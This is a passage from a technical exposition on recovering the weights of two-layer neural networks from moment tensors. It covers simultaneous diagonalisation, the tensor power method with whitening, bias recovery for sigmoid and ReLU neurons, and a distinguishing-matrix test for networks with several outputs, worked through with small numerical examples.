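The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors, so z is standard normal in k dimensions and every u_i still has length one. This is the original problem with k inputs instead of d. The small fourth moment is the average of y He_4(z), which can be computed without building the d × d × d × d array. For d = 50 and k = 10, the array shrinks from 6.25 million entries to 10,000, and the typical norm of a single Hermite tensor falls from 2,650 to about 130.

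With a finite sample, V is only approximate. The later steps can't recover the part of a weight vector that falls outside the estimated span, so the error in step 2 limits how accurate the final weights can be. Zhong and colleagues split the data into three parts, one for V, one for the small tensor, and one for the signs and lengths. If the same samples were used for both V and the tensor, V would depend on their random errors, and the average of y He_4(Vᵀx) would no longer be unbiased.

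It also helps to draw α, the random vector that reduces the tensor to order three, in k dimensions after the projection, because any part of α outside the span of the weights adds sampling noise but no signal.

### Simultaneous diagonalisation

The simplest way to carry out step 4 uses two matrices. To keep the notation light, write w_i for the projected weights u_i, so that d = k from here on, and let W be the square matrix with rows w_i. Contracting M_4 with a vector u along two of its four indices leaves a matrix:

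M_4(u, u) = c_4 (a_1 (u·w_1)² w_1w_1ᵀ + … + a_k (u·w_k)² w_kw_kᵀ)

Let D_a be the diagonal matrix of the output weights and D_u the diagonal matrix of the numbers (u·w_i)². Then M_2 = c_2 Wᵀ D_a W and M_4(u, u) = c_4 Wᵀ D_a D_u W. Multiplying the second by the inverse of the first cancels D_a and one copy of W:

M_4(u, u) M_2⁻¹ = (c_4/c_2) Wᵀ D_u (Wᵀ)⁻¹ = −Wᵀ D_u (Wᵀ)⁻¹

The right side is an eigendecomposition. The eigenvectors are the columns of Wᵀ, which are the weights, and the eigenvalues are −(u·w_i)². The output weights do not appear in it, so their signs don't matter.

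As an example, let d = k = 2, w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (1, 1). These are the weights that the second moment alone could not identify in the previous section. Writing matrices row by row,

M_2/c_2 = [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]], with inverse [[1, −0.75], [−0.75, 2.125]]

Take u = (1, 0). Then u·w_1 = 1 and u·w_2 = 0.6, so

M_4(u, u)/c_4 = w_1w_1ᵀ + 0.36 w_2w_2ᵀ = [[1.1296, 0.1728], [0.1728, 0.2304]]

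The ratio c_4/c_2 is −1, and the product is

M_4(u, u) M_2⁻¹ = −[[1, −0.48], [0, 0.36]]

The matrix has eigenvalues −1 and −0.36. The eigenvector for −1 is (1, 0). An eigenvector (p, q) for −0.36 must satisfy 0.64p = 0.48q, which gives (0.6, 0.8) after scaling to length one. These two eigenvectors are the true weights.

An eigenvector routine returns each vector with an arbitrary sign, so suppose it gives (1, 0) and (−0.6, −0.8). The output weights can be found before the signs, because w_iw_iᵀ is the same for either sign of w_i. The lower right entry of M_2/c_2 gives 0.64 a_2 = 0.64, and the upper left entry gives a_1 + 0.36 a_2 = 1.36, so both output weights are 1.

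The first moment then fixes the signs. It is E[yx] = ½(w_1 + w_2) = (0.8, 0.4), so the signs s_1 and s_2 must satisfy

s_1 (1, 0) + s_2 (−0.6, −0.8) = (1.6, 0.8)

The second coordinate gives s_2 = −1, and the first then gives s_1 = 1. Flipping the sign of the second vector completes the network. With real data, the solutions are close to 1 and −1, and we keep only their signs.

The choice of u affects whether the weights can be recovered and how accurately. If u points along (2, 1), which bisects the angle between the weights, then u·w_1 and u·w_2 are equal. The product is then a multiple of the identity, so every vector is an eigenvector and the eigenvectors don't identify the weights. Directions near the bisector work with exact moments but magnify sampling error. For example, if sampling error adds 0.05 to both off-diagonal entries of M_4(u, u)/c_4, the two directions recovered with u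 = (1, 0) are off by about 5 degrees each. With u turned 20 degrees towards w_2, the eigenvalues are closer together, at −0.88 and −0.70, and the same error puts the two directions off by 16 and 27 degrees.

Since the eigenvalues can be observed, one can try several random vectors u and keep the one whose eigenvalues are furthest apart. This helps less with many neurons, because the smallest gap among k random numbers is typically of order 1/k². *Tensor decompositions for learning latent variable models* (2012) criticizes the method mainly for relying on a single random contraction.

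Simultaneous diagonalisation also works without a second moment. Contracting a tensor with two different random vectors gives two matrices, one of which can replace M_2. This version is called Jennrich's algorithm.

### The tensor power method

The alternative uses the whole third-order tensor at once. Let T = λ_1 w_1^{⊗3} + … + λ_k w_k^{⊗3}, which for a ReLU network is M_4/c_4 contracted once with α, so that λ_i = a_i (α·w_i). Suppose for the moment that the w_i are perpendicular. Start from a random unit vector u and repeat

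u ← T(I, u, u) / ‖T(I, u, u)‖, where T(I, u, u) = λ_1 (u·w_1)² w_1 + … + λ_k (u·w_k)² w_k

Each round squares the component of u along every w_i and multiplies the result by λ_i. The component whose product with λ_i is largest soon outgrows the rest, so u converges to the corresponding w_i. Subtracting that weight's rank-one term from T and repeating the process gives the next weight.

The tensor power method squares the components at each step, so it can recover individual weights even when their coefficients are equal. The ordinary power method for matrices, which lacks this squaring, finds only the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and if two eigenvectors share that eigenvalue, it converges to an arbitrary mixture of them. Mixtures of several weights can also be fixed points of the tensor method, but they are unstable, and *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) states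 that a random starting point has probability zero of failing to reach a true component.

The weights of a network are rarely perpendicular, so a preparatory step called whitening makes them so. Write M_2/c_2 = UΓUᵀ, where the columns of U are the eigenvectors and Γ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, and set B = UΓ^{−1/2}. The vectors q_i = √a_i Bᵀw_i then satisfy

q_1q_1ᵀ + … + q_kq_kᵀ = Bᵀ(M_2/c_2)B = I

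Any k vectors in k dimensions with this property are perpendicular and have length one. Applying B to all three sides of T gives a tensor built from the q_i, which the power method can take apart. To undo the whitening, compute UΓ^{1/2}q_i, which equals √a_i w_i. Its direction is the weight, and its squared length is the output weight. (The length can play this role only because the convention fixes ‖w_i‖ = 1. The two moments alone leave the scale open.)

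In the example, the eigenvectors of M_2/c_2 are (2, 1)/√5 and (1, −2)/√5, with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. Whitening turns w_1 into (0.707, 0.707) and w_2 into (0.707, −0.707), which are indeed perpendicular. With α = (1, 0) the coefficients are 1 and 0.6. If the iteration starts at (1, 0), halfway between the two, the ratio of the second component to the first goes

1 → 0.6 → 0.216 → 0.028 → 0.0005

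After four rounds, the vector is within 0.03 degrees of the whitened w_1, and undoing the whitening gives (1, 0). A starting vector with a ratio above 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 would have converged to the whitened w_2 instead.

Whitening requires M_2/c_2 to have only positive eigenvalues, which means positive output weights. When some output weights are negative, using the absolute values of the eigenvalues can fail to make the weight vectors perpendicular, although *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* suggests this fix and expects the rest of the analysis to need only minor changes. If the example's output weights are changed to 1 and −1, M_2/c_2 becomes [[0.64, −0.48], [−0.48, −0.64]], with eigenvalues 0.8 and −0.8. Since both have the same absolute value, the whitening matrix only rotates and rescales the weight vectors. They stay 53 degrees apart, but the power method needs them to be perpendicular.

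One can look for a better matrix by contracting M_4 with two different random vectors u and v, which makes the matrix's coefficients a_i (u·w_i)(v·w_i). The eigenvalues show whether all the coefficients have the same sign. For k perpendicular weights, the signs all agree with probability 2^{1−k}, or about once in 512 attempts for ten neurons.

If all output weights are positive, the power method is safer than simultaneous diagonalisation because it doesn't depend on the gaps in one random contraction and, according to *Tensor decompositions for learning latent variable models*, its error grows only mildly with k. If the signs are mixed, simultaneous diagonalisation works unchanged. Contracting with many random vectors and searching for one set of directions that nearly diagonalises all the resulting matrices can make it less sensitive to u. Zhong and colleagues use an existing routine of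 this kind, with 100 random projections in their experiments.

### Lengths, output signs and the noiseless assumption

Zhong and colleagues keep the scale in the weight vector, so every output weight a_i is +1 or −1 and the lengths ‖w_i‖ are unknown. Once the directions ŵ_i are known up to sign, two linear systems give the lengths and signs. For the ReLU, writing M_2 as a combination of the matrices ŵ_iŵ_iᵀ gives coefficients c_2 a_i ‖w_i‖, which determine both ‖w_i‖ and a_i. Writing M_1 as a combination of the ŵ_i then shows which directions need flipping. Recovering the lengths and signs this way requires an activation for which φ(ct) is a power of c times φ(t), such as the ReLU or squared ReLU but not the sigmoid.

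An output weight can only be +1 or −1, so a rough estimate is enough to determine it exactly. The theorem guarantees exact output weights and approximate weight vectors, which gradient descent then uses as its starting point.

The theorem assumes noiseless labels. The moment formulas don't need this assumption, and the algorithm runs the same way on noisy labels, but the proof doesn't bound the extra sampling error that noise adds to the averages. It is reasonable to expect the tensor stage to work on noisy data with a larger sample, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

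Their experiments also tested an easier case than the ReLU. They used the squared ReLU, with five neurons, a condition number of 2, between 10 and 100 inputs (d) and up to 10,000 noiseless samples. The sample size needed for a given error after the tensor stage grew roughly in proportion to d, as the theorem predicts. But the squared ReLU has a non-zero third-order moment, so these runs did not use the fourth-order tensor that an ordinary ReLU network requires.

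### Sigmoid neurons with biases

A bias b_i moves the point at which a neuron switches on, so the procedure has to find k more numbers. *Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity* gives an algorithm for this case, NN-LIFT (Neural Network LearnIng using Feature Tensors). Its model is

E[y | x] = a_1 σ(w_1·x + b_1) + … + a_k σ(w_k·x + b_k) + b_0

where σ is a sigmoidal function with σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), the weights have length one, and the input density p is known. The label may be a binary class, 0 or 1, in which case the noise depends on x. The proof allows this as long as the noise has mean zero at each x and light tails.

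The first stage finds the weights. It averages y S_3(x), where S_3 is the third-order score function, whitens the resulting tensor with the average of y S_2(x), and runs the tensor power method from many starting points. For normal inputs there is no need to store the tensor. One round of the iteration only needs the vector T(I, u, u), which is the average over samples of

y ((u·x)² x − ‖u‖² x − 2(u·x) u)

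This takes about nd operations per round.

Whitening is the weak point of this stage. The coefficient of neuron i in the second moment is a_i E[σ″(w_i·x + b_i)]. For normal inputs, the average of σ″ has the opposite sign to the bias and is zero without a bias. When a coefficient vanishes, NN-LIFT contracts the third-order tensor with a random vector θ and whitens with the resulting matrix instead. With either matrix, the coefficients usually have mixed signs, so the whitened weights are not perpendicular. Replacing the power method with Jennrich's algorithm, applied to two random contractions of the third-order tensor, would avoid this problem.

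The second stage finds the biases with a Fourier transform, which writes a function as a combination of waves, each with a frequency vector ω. Dividing each label by the density turns an average over samples into a plain integral over x:

E[(y/p(x)) e^{−2πi ω·x}] = ∫ f(x) e^{−2πi ω·x} dx

The right side is the Fourier transform of f at ω. A neuron σ(w_l·x + b_l) varies only along w_l, so its transform is zero at every frequency that isn't parallel to w_l. Evaluating the transform near ω = ½w_l therefore isolates neuron l. Shifting a function by b multiplies its transform at this frequency by e^{πib}, so subtracting the phase σ has without a shift from the measured phase (the angle of the complex number) and dividing by π gives the bias. A positive output weight does not affect the phase. Because phases repeat every 2π, the method needs biases between −1 and 1. NN-LIFT draws one random frequency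 per sample from a small cap around ½ŵ_l, because the estimated direction ŵ_l is slightly off.

An implementation needs to change two details of the published procedure. The procedure omits the factor 2π from the exponent, which would make the phase shift b/2 instead of πb. It also uses frequencies from the caps around both ½ŵ_l and −½ŵ_l. The transform of a real function has opposite phases at opposite frequencies, so averaging over both caps gives a real number and loses the information about the bias.

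Dividing by p(x) is a more serious difficulty. For 50 standard normal inputs, the logarithm of 1/p(x) has a standard deviation of 5 across samples. A sample one standard deviation above the mean counts about 150 times as much as a typical one, so a few distant points dominate the average. The theorem avoids the problem by assuming bounded inputs whose density stays above a fixed positive number. *Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity* also describes a simpler method, which adds the neurons one at a time with their estimated weights and searches a grid for each one's bias and output weight. The search has only two dimensions per neuron because the weights are already known, and this method looks like the better choice for roughly normal inputs.

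The last stage is a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Compute the hidden values h = σ(Ŵx + b̂) for every sample, append a 1 for the constant b_0, and solve

(â, b̂_0) = ((1/n) Σ_j h_jh_jᵀ + λI)⁻¹ (1/n) Σ_j y_jh_j

where λ is the size of the penalty. The penalty keeps the inverse stable when two neurons respond almost alike.

The regression also corrects for the sign ambiguity. A third-order tensor doesn't change if w_i and its coefficient both change sign. If the recovered w_i has the wrong sign, the Fourier stage returns −b_i instead of b_i. Since a_i σ(t) = a_i − a_i σ(−t), the regression then uses output weight −a_i and adds a_i to the constant. The recovered network computes the right function, although some neurons have the signs of w_i, b_i and a_i flipped. This doesn't work for ReLU neurons, because φ(t) and φ(−t) differ by the linear function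 t, which a constant can't replace.

### ReLU neurons with biases

Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations*, treat the case y = a_1 φ(w_1·x + b_1) + … + a_k φ(w_k·x + b_k) with standard normal inputs. Let p(b) be the standard normal density at b, and Φ(b) the probability that a standard normal number is below b. The coefficient of neuron i in each moment is then

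| Moment | Coefficient | Vanishes at |
|---|---|---|
| M_1 | a_i Φ(b_i) | never |
| M_2 | a_i p(b_i) | never |
| M_3 | −a_i b_i p(b_i) | b_i = 0 |
| M_4 | a_i (b_i² − 1) p(b_i) | b_i = 1 or −1 |

The coefficient at order m ≥ 2 is (−1)^m a_i He_{m−2}(b_i) p(b_i). A neuron's coefficient can be zero in the third moment or the fourth, but not in both. Awasthi and colleagues prove that no two consecutive Hermite polynomials are zero at the same point, and they give a lower bound on the larger of the two absolute values. For the pair used here, b and b² − 1, their stated bound of 0.71 is slightly too high, since both have absolute value 0.618 at b = 0.618. The argument still holds because it only requires a positive bound.

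Their algorithm for linearly independent weights decomposes both tensors:

1. Run Jennrich's algorithm on M_3, and again on M_4 reshaped into a d × d × d² array. The rank of each tensor, reshaped into a matrix, gives the number of neurons visible in it.
2. Merge the two lists of directions, treating v and −v as the same.
3. Write M_2 as a combination of the matrices ŵ_iŵ_iᵀ and M_3 as a combination of the tensors ŵ_i^{⊗3}. If the coefficients are ζ_2 and ζ_3, then b_i = −ζ_3/ζ_2 and a_i = ζ_2 √(2π) e^{b_i²/2}.
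4. Solve z_1 a_1 ŵ_1 + … + z_k a_k ŵ_k = M_1. Each z_i should be Φ(b_i) or −Φ(b_i), and a negative value means that both ŵ_i and b_i need flipping.

With biases b_1 = 1 and b_2 = 0 in the earlier example, the third moment contains only the first neuron, with coefficient −0.242, and the fourth contains only the second, with coefficient −0.399. If Jennrich's algorithm returns the first weight as (−1, 0), then ζ_2 = ζ_3 = 0.242, so the estimated bias is −1 and the output weight is 0.242 · 2.507 · 1.649 = 1. The first moment is 0.841 w_1 + 0.5 w_2 = (1.141, 0.4), and solving for the z_i gives z_1 = −0.841 and z_2 = 0.5. Because z_1 is negative, the first neuron needs flipping, which restores the weight (1, 0) and the bias 1.

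If the weights are linearly independent, one could also skip the merging. The second moment contains every neuron, so all the weights are eigenvectors of (M_3(u) + M_4(v, v)) M_2⁻¹. The eigenvalue of neuron i is (b_i² − 1)(v·w_i)² − b_i (u·w_i), and these eigenvalues are all different for random u and v. A neuron that is missing from one tensor can still be recovered. In the example, M_4(v, v) M_2⁻¹ alone has the eigenvalue 0 for the first neuron, and the corresponding eigenvector is still w_1.

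The general version of the algorithm allows more neurons than inputs, but it uses higher moments. It requires the tensors w_i^{⊗ℓ} to be linearly independent for some ℓ, and it decomposes the moments of orders 2ℓ + 1 and 2ℓ + 2. With 10 inputs and ℓ = 2, it can handle up to 54 neurons for almost all weights, using the fifth moment and the sixth, which has a million entries. When there are more neurons than inputs, the weight vectors w_i are linearly dependent, so step 4 no longer has a unique solution, and the algorithm returns each pair (w_i, b_i) only up to a common sign.

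No method can resolve the sign ambiguity described in the first section if the vectors a_i w_i and the numbers a_i b_i of the flipped neurons each sum to zero. In all other cases the data determine the signs, but this algorithm doesn't recover them when the weights are dependent.

### Neurons with very large biases

A ReLU neuron with bias 5 and a unit weight is off only when w·x is below −5, which happens about once in 3.5 million samples. On a much smaller dataset, it will almost certainly look like the linear function w·x + 5. If there are two such neurons, the data determine only the sum of their linear functions, which has weight a_1w_1 + a_2w_2 and bias a_1b_1 + a_2b_2, so no method can separate them. A neuron with bias −5 is on equally rarely, so it will usually output zero on every sample.

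The moments show the same effect more gradually. Every coefficient from order two upwards contains the factor p(b_i), which is 90 times smaller at b = 3 than at b = 0. Reaching the same relative accuracy at b = 3 therefore takes about 8,000 times as many samples, and b = 4 takes another 1,100 times as many as b = 3. Awasthi and colleagues therefore guarantee recovery of the parameters only for neurons whose bias is below a threshold that grows like the square root of log(1/ε), where ε is the required accuracy. Requiring higher accuracy, which takes more samples, also extends the range of recoverable biases, but very slowly.

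The neurons above the threshold are easy to handle for prediction, since together they are close to one linear function. For each neuron recovered from the moments, the second stage of the method creates the two features φ(ŵ_i·x + b̂_i) and φ(−ŵ_i·x − b̂_i), so it doesn't matter which sign is correct. It adds the coordinates of x and a constant to cover the remaining neurons. It then fits the labels by least squares on the half of the data not used for the moments, leaving out samples with extremely large features.

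The fitted function is again a small ReLU network. Because φ(−t) = φ(t) − t, each pair of features reduces to one ReLU plus a linear function. The linear functions sum to a single linear function ℓ(x), which two more neurons can represent as ℓ = φ(ℓ) − φ(−ℓ). The network has at most k + 2 neurons and predicts well even when some of the original neurons cannot be recovered.

Awasthi and colleagues also assume noiseless labels, but their first stage depends on this less than the theorem of Zhong and colleagues does. The analysis of that stage requires only that the estimated moments be close to the true ones, so zero-mean label noise of bounded variance just increases the number of samples needed. They analyse the regression stage only for exact labels, but least squares normally tolerates zero-mean noise, so an extension to noisy labels seems likely.

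## Networks with several outputs: isolating one neuron at a time

The methods of the previous section need inputs with a known density. The algorithm of Ge, Kuditipudi and colleagues instead needs symmetric inputs and a network with at least as many outputs as neurons. In this section the labels are noiseless, so y = Aφ(Wx). We first assume that the network has exactly k outputs and that the k × k matrix A is invertible.

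Take a vector u of k numbers and combine the outputs into a single number, ŷ = u·y. Then

ŷ = c_1 φ(w_1·x) + … + c_k φ(w_k·x), with c = Aᵀu

Every u therefore gives a one-output network with the same hidden neurons, whose output weights are c. If only one entry of c is non-zero, ŷ depends on only one neuron. Up to scale, exactly k vectors u achieve this. They are the rows of A⁻¹, because row i of A⁻¹ times A has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere.

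Let z_i be row i of A⁻¹, scaled to length one. Then z_i·y = λ_i φ(w_i·x) = φ(λ_i w_i·x) for some λ_i > 0. The pairs (x, z_i·y) are therefore samples from a single ReLU neuron with weight λ_i w_i, which the three-line estimator from the first section recovers. To find the z_i without knowing A, we need a test that uses only x and ŷ and distinguishes pure neurons from mixtures.

### The second-moment test

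Let g be the least-squares linear fit of ŷ on x, without a constant, and let r = ŷ − g be the residual. For a single neuron and symmetric inputs, the identity from the first section gives g = ½ w·x and r = ½|w·x|, so g and r have the same magnitude at every input.

The simplest test checks whether E[g²] = E[r²]. Least squares makes g and r uncorrelated, so E[ŷ²] = E[g²] + E[r²], and the test becomes E[ŷ²] = 2E[g²], or

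E[ŷ²] = 2 E[ŷx]ᵀ E[xxᵀ]⁻¹ E[ŷx]

Ge and colleagues state it in this form, which means that a linear fit explains exactly half of a pure neuron's mean square.

For a mixture, the fitted value is ½ Σ c_i (w_i·x) and the residual is ½ Σ c_i |w_i·x|. When we square both and subtract, the terms with c_i² cancel. For each pair i < j, what remains is ½c_i c_j times (w_i·x)(w_j·x) − |w_i·x||w_j·x|. This difference is zero if the two inner products have the same sign, and twice their product if the signs are opposite. Hence, at every input,

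g² − r² = the sum of c_i c_j (w_i·x)(w_j·x) over the pairs i < j whose inner products have opposite signs

Taking the average gives E[g²] − E[r²] = Σ c_i c_j m_ij, where m_ij is the average over all inputs of (w_i·x)(w_j·x), with the product set to zero unless w_i·x and w_j·x have opposite signs. Each m_ij is negative unless the two never have opposite signs.

With two neurons there is only one term, so the test works. With three or more, positive and negative terms can cancel. For example, with three perpendicular unit weights and standard normal inputs, every m_ij is −1/π, so a mixture passes whenever c_1c_2 + c_1c_3 + c_2c_3 = 0. The mixture 2φ(x_1) + 2φ(x_2) − φ(x_3) satisfies this, since 4 − 2 − 2 = 0. Its mean square is 4.5 and a linear fit explains half of that, 2.25, so the test wrongly accepts the mixture as a pure neuron. Many other mixtures also pass, because one equation in three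 unknowns has a whole cone of solutions.

### The fourth-order test and the distinguishing matrix

The remedy is to weight the difference g² − r² by the products of input coordinates before averaging:

f(u) = E[(g² − r²) xxᵀ]

This is a d × d matrix instead of a single number. Since g² − r² = 2ŷg − ŷ², it equals 2E[ŷg xxᵀ] − E[ŷ² xxᵀ], which is how Ge and colleagues write it. Its ingredients are moments of total order four, with either one label and three inputs or two labels and two inputs. The formula for g² − r² gives

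f(u) = Σ_{i<j} c_i c_j N_ij, with N_ij = E[(w_i·x)(w_j·x) xxᵀ 1{(w_i·x)(w_j·x) ≤ 0}]

where the factor 1{…} is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise.

The distinguishing matrix N has one column for each pair of neurons, and column ij lists the d² entries of N_ij. N depends on the hidden weights and the input distribution, but not on A. For a network with 50 inputs and ten neurons, N has 45 columns and 2,500 rows, of which 1,275 are distinct because xxᵀ is symmetric.

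If the columns of N are linearly independent, f(u) = 0 forces every product c_i c_j with i ≠ j to be zero, so at most one c_i is non-zero. Since A is invertible, c is non-zero whenever u is, so a non-zero u passes the test only if it is a multiple of some z_i, that is, a pure neuron. Every z_i does pass, since f(z_i) = 0. The false positive from the previous test now fails because f has the entry 2 in position (1, 2). Of the three matrices in the sum, only N_12 has a non-zero entry there, which is ½, and the coefficient of N_12 is 4.

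If two neurons have the same sign on every input, their column of N is zero, so the rank condition fails. As the first section explained, no method can separate such neurons.

The test becomes simpler when the data contain labels for both x and −x, for example because someone made the inputs symmetric by adding negatives. Going from x to −x changes the sign of g but leaves r unchanged, so ŷ(x) = r + g, ŷ(−x) = r − g, and

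g² − r² = −ŷ(x) ŷ(−x)

A pure neuron outputs zero at x or at −x, so this product is always zero. With noiseless labels, each pair of inputs x and −x gives an exact equation for u, (u·y(x))(u·y(−x)) = 0, without regression or averaging. This also works for any other activation that is zero for negative arguments and positive for positive ones, as long as the matching N has full rank. For those activations, the single-neuron estimator would need replacing.

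### Making the equations linear

The condition f(u) = 0 is a system of quadratic equations in the entries of u, and solving such systems is NP-hard in general. Ge and colleagues treat each product u_a u_b as a separate variable. These variables form a symmetric k × k matrix U with k(k + 1)/2 distinct entries, and f is linear in them. So there is a matrix T such that T vec(U) = f(u) whenever U = uuᵀ, where vec(U) lists the distinct entries of U.

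The price is that the linear system ignores the requirement U = uuᵀ, so it may have solutions that do not correspond to any u. For most quadratic systems this makes the trick useless. Here we can say exactly what the extra solutions are. The coefficient c_i c_j is entry (i, j) of Aᵀuuᵀ A, so for a general symmetric U,

T vec(U) = Σ_{i<j} (AᵀUA)_ij N_ij

If N has full column rank, the right side is zero exactly when all off-diagonal entries of AᵀUA are zero. Then AᵀUA = D for some diagonal matrix D, and U = (A⁻¹)ᵀ D A⁻¹, which is a weighted sum of the matrices z_1z_1ᵀ, …, z_kz_kᵀ. Every such sum also solves the system, so the null space of T (the set of solutions of T vec(U) = 0) consists of exactly these sums and has dimension k. With ten neurons, T has 55 columns and rank 45, and its null space has dimension 10.

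The idea comes from FOOBI (Fourth-Order-Only Blind Identification), an algorithm that De Lathauwer, Castaing and Cardoso published in 2007. FOOBI splits a fourth-order tensor into rank-one pieces, even when the number of pieces exceeds the tensor's side length. As *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* explains, it starts from the span of some unknown rank-one matrices and recovers the matrices. A matrix has rank at most one exactly when all its 2 × 2 determinants are zero. These determinants are quadratic, so FOOBI also replaces products of unknowns with new variables. In the neural network algorithm, the pure-neuron test takes the place of the determinants.

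FOOBI's inventors claimed that it works for almost all n × n × n × n tensors of rank up to n(n + 1)/2. *Computing linear sections of varieties* (2022) gives a counterexample to one of their lemmas about almost all inputs and proves a corrected guarantee. *Improving the Threshold for Finding Rank-1 Matrices in a Subspace* (2025) raises the proven rank to ½(n − 2)², which matches the original claim to leading order. The error does not affect the neural network algorithm, whose null-space argument uses the rank of N instead of that lemma.

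### From the null space to the weights

A linear algebra routine returns some basis of the null space, and each basis element is usually a linear combination of all the z_i z_iᵀ. Simultaneous diagonalisation separates them, as in the one-output case. Two random combinations X and Y of the basis elements both have the form ZᵀDZ, where Z is the matrix with rows z_i and D is diagonal, so the eigenvectors of XY⁻¹ are the z_i. With probability one the eigenvalues all differ. In their experiments, Ge and colleagues found that diagonalising many random combinations at once was more reliable than using two.

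Each eigenvector has an arbitrary sign. The average of z_i·y is λ_i E[φ(w_i·x)], and a ReLU is never negative, so a negative average means z_i has the wrong sign and needs flipping.

The whole procedure is short:

1. Estimate E[xxᵀ] and E[yxᵀ], and compute B = E[yxᵀ] E[xxᵀ]⁻¹.
2. For every sample, compute the fitted outputs g = Bx and the residuals r = y − g, which are now vectors of length k.
3. For each pair of outputs a ≤ b, average (g_a g_b − r_a r_b) xxᵀ over the samples, and double the result if a < b. This is the column of T for the product u_a u_b.
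4. Find the k right singular vectors of T with the smallest singular values, and write each as a symmetric k × k matrix.
5. Form two random combinations X and Y of these matrices and compute the eigenvectors z_i of XY⁻¹.
6. Flip every z_i for which z_i·E[y] is negative.
7. Return V = 2ZB as the hidden weights and Z⁻¹ as the output weights.

Step 7 applies the single-neuron estimator to all k pure neurons at once. Row i of V is λ_i w_i and column i of Z⁻¹ is a_i/λ_i, so the two scale factors cancel in the network's output. The usual rescaling restores unit-length weights.

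Ge and colleagues prove that, given exact moments, the returned network computes the same function as the true one if A, W, E[xxᵀ] and N all have full rank.

### An example with two neurons

Let w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (0.6, 0.8), a_1 = (2, 1) and a_2 = (1, 1). Suppose the input is (2, 1), (−2, −1), (1, −2) or (−1, 2), each with probability ¼. This distribution is symmetric and far from normal, and E[xxᵀ] = 2.5I.

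The algorithm takes only the first two columns of the table as input and computes the other two. Here E[yxᵀ] = [[3.25, 1], [2, 1]], so B = [[1.3, 0.4], [0.8, 0.4]].

| Input x | Label y | Fitted outputs g | Residuals r |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (6, 4) | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| (−2, −1) | (0, 0) | (−3, −2) | (3, 2) |
| (1, −2) | (2, 1) | (0.5, 0) | (1.5, 1) |
| (−1, 2) | (1, 1) | (−0.5, 0) | (1.5, 1) |

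On the first two inputs both neurons have the same sign. There ggᵀ equals rrᵀ, and these inputs contribute nothing to T. On the other two, ggᵀ − rrᵀ = [[−2, −1.5], [−1.5, −1]], which for a general u gives −(2u_1² + 3u_1u_2 + u_2²). These two inputs make up half of the distribution, and both have xxᵀ = [[1, −2], [−2, 4]]. The rows of T for the positions (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2) are therefore

- (−1, −1.5, −0.5)
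- (2, 3, 1)
- (−4, −6, −2)

where the columns stand for u_1², u_1u_2 and u_2². All three rows are multiples of (2, 3, 1), so T has rank one, and its null space contains every (p, q, s) with 2p + 3q + s = 0. Two independent solutions are (1, 0, −2) and (0, 1, −3). As symmetric matrices they are

X = [[1, 0], [0, −2]] and Y = [[0, 1], [1, −3]]

Neither X nor Y has rank one, so neither corresponds to a vector u. The matrix XY⁻¹ = [[3, 1], [−2, 0]] has eigenvalues 2 and 1, with eigenvectors (1, −1) and (1, −2).

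The average label is (2.25, 1.5). Its inner product with (1, −1) is 0.75, so this vector keeps its sign. With (1, −2) it is −0.75, so that vector becomes (−1, 2). With Z = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]], step 7 gives

2ZB = [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]] and Z⁻¹ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]

These are the true hidden weights (as rows) and the true output weights (as columns). The combination y_1 − y_2 isolates the first neuron, and 2y_2 − y_1 isolates the second. The scale needed no adjustment because the eigenvectors happened to equal rows of A⁻¹ exactly.

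The shortcut for paired inputs gives the same vectors directly. The labels at (1, −2) and (−1, 2) yield the equation (2u_1 + u_2)(u_1 + u_2) = 0, whose solutions are the multiples of (1, −2) and (1, −1).

### More outputs than neurons

If the network has l outputs and l > k, the test also accepts vectors that isolate no neuron. Any u with uᵀA = 0 gives ŷ = 0 at every input, so it passes trivially, and these vectors enlarge the null space of T.

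The labels can first be reduced to k numbers. By the first-moment formula, E[yxᵀ] = ½AW E[xxᵀ]. If the rows of W are linearly independent and E[xxᵀ] is invertible, the columns of this matrix span the same space as the columns of A. Let P be the l × k matrix whose columns are the left singular vectors of E[yxᵀ] with non-zero singular values. The reduced labels Pᵀy come from a network with the same hidden weights and the square, invertible output matrix PᵀA, so the algorithm applies to them. Multiplying the recovered output weights by P gives the weights for the original outputs, since PPᵀA = A. Ge and colleagues use half the samples to find P and the other half for the remaining steps.

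The reduction also gives the number of neurons, k, which is the rank of E[yxᵀ]. It saves a lot of computation too. With 1,000 outputs and ten neurons, it cuts T from 500,500 columns to 55.

### Choosing between the two routes

When the inputs are normal and the network has at least two outputs, there is an option that is cheaper than both the one-output route of the previous section and the pure-neuron route. For any u,

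E[(u·y)(xxᵀ − I)] = c_2 (u·a_1 w_1w_1ᵀ + … + u·a_k w_kw_kᵀ)

with c_2 as before. Two different vectors u give two matrices, and simultaneous diagonalisation then finds the w_i if they are linearly independent and no two a_i are proportional. The weights from the example show how this works with normal inputs. The first output gives [[2.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]] and the second gives [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]], up to c_2. The first matrix times the inverse of the second is [[2, −0.75], [0, 1]], whose eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). This uses only second-order Hermite tensors, so it avoids the much larger sampling noise of order four.

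| | One output | Two or more outputs | At least k outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Normal, or known density | Normal, or known density | Any symmetric distribution |
| Output weights | None zero | No two a_i proportional | a_i linearly independent |
| Hidden weights | Linearly independent | Linearly independent | N has full rank |
| Moments, without biases | One label, four inputs | One label, two inputs | One label and three inputs; two of each |
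| Biases | Possible | Possible | Not possible |

If there are more than k outputs, the last column also needs linearly independent hidden weights for the reduction step. Ge and colleagues still list this condition for exactly k outputs, but their proof for exact moments uses only the rank of N. For example, three weights in the plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees are linearly dependent, but with standard normal inputs their distinguishing matrix has full rank, and the algorithm recovers them from three outputs. Linearly independent output weights also rule out the ambiguity from the first section in which several neurons can change sign together, because the matrices a_i w_iᵀ of those neurons would have to sum to zero, which is impossible.

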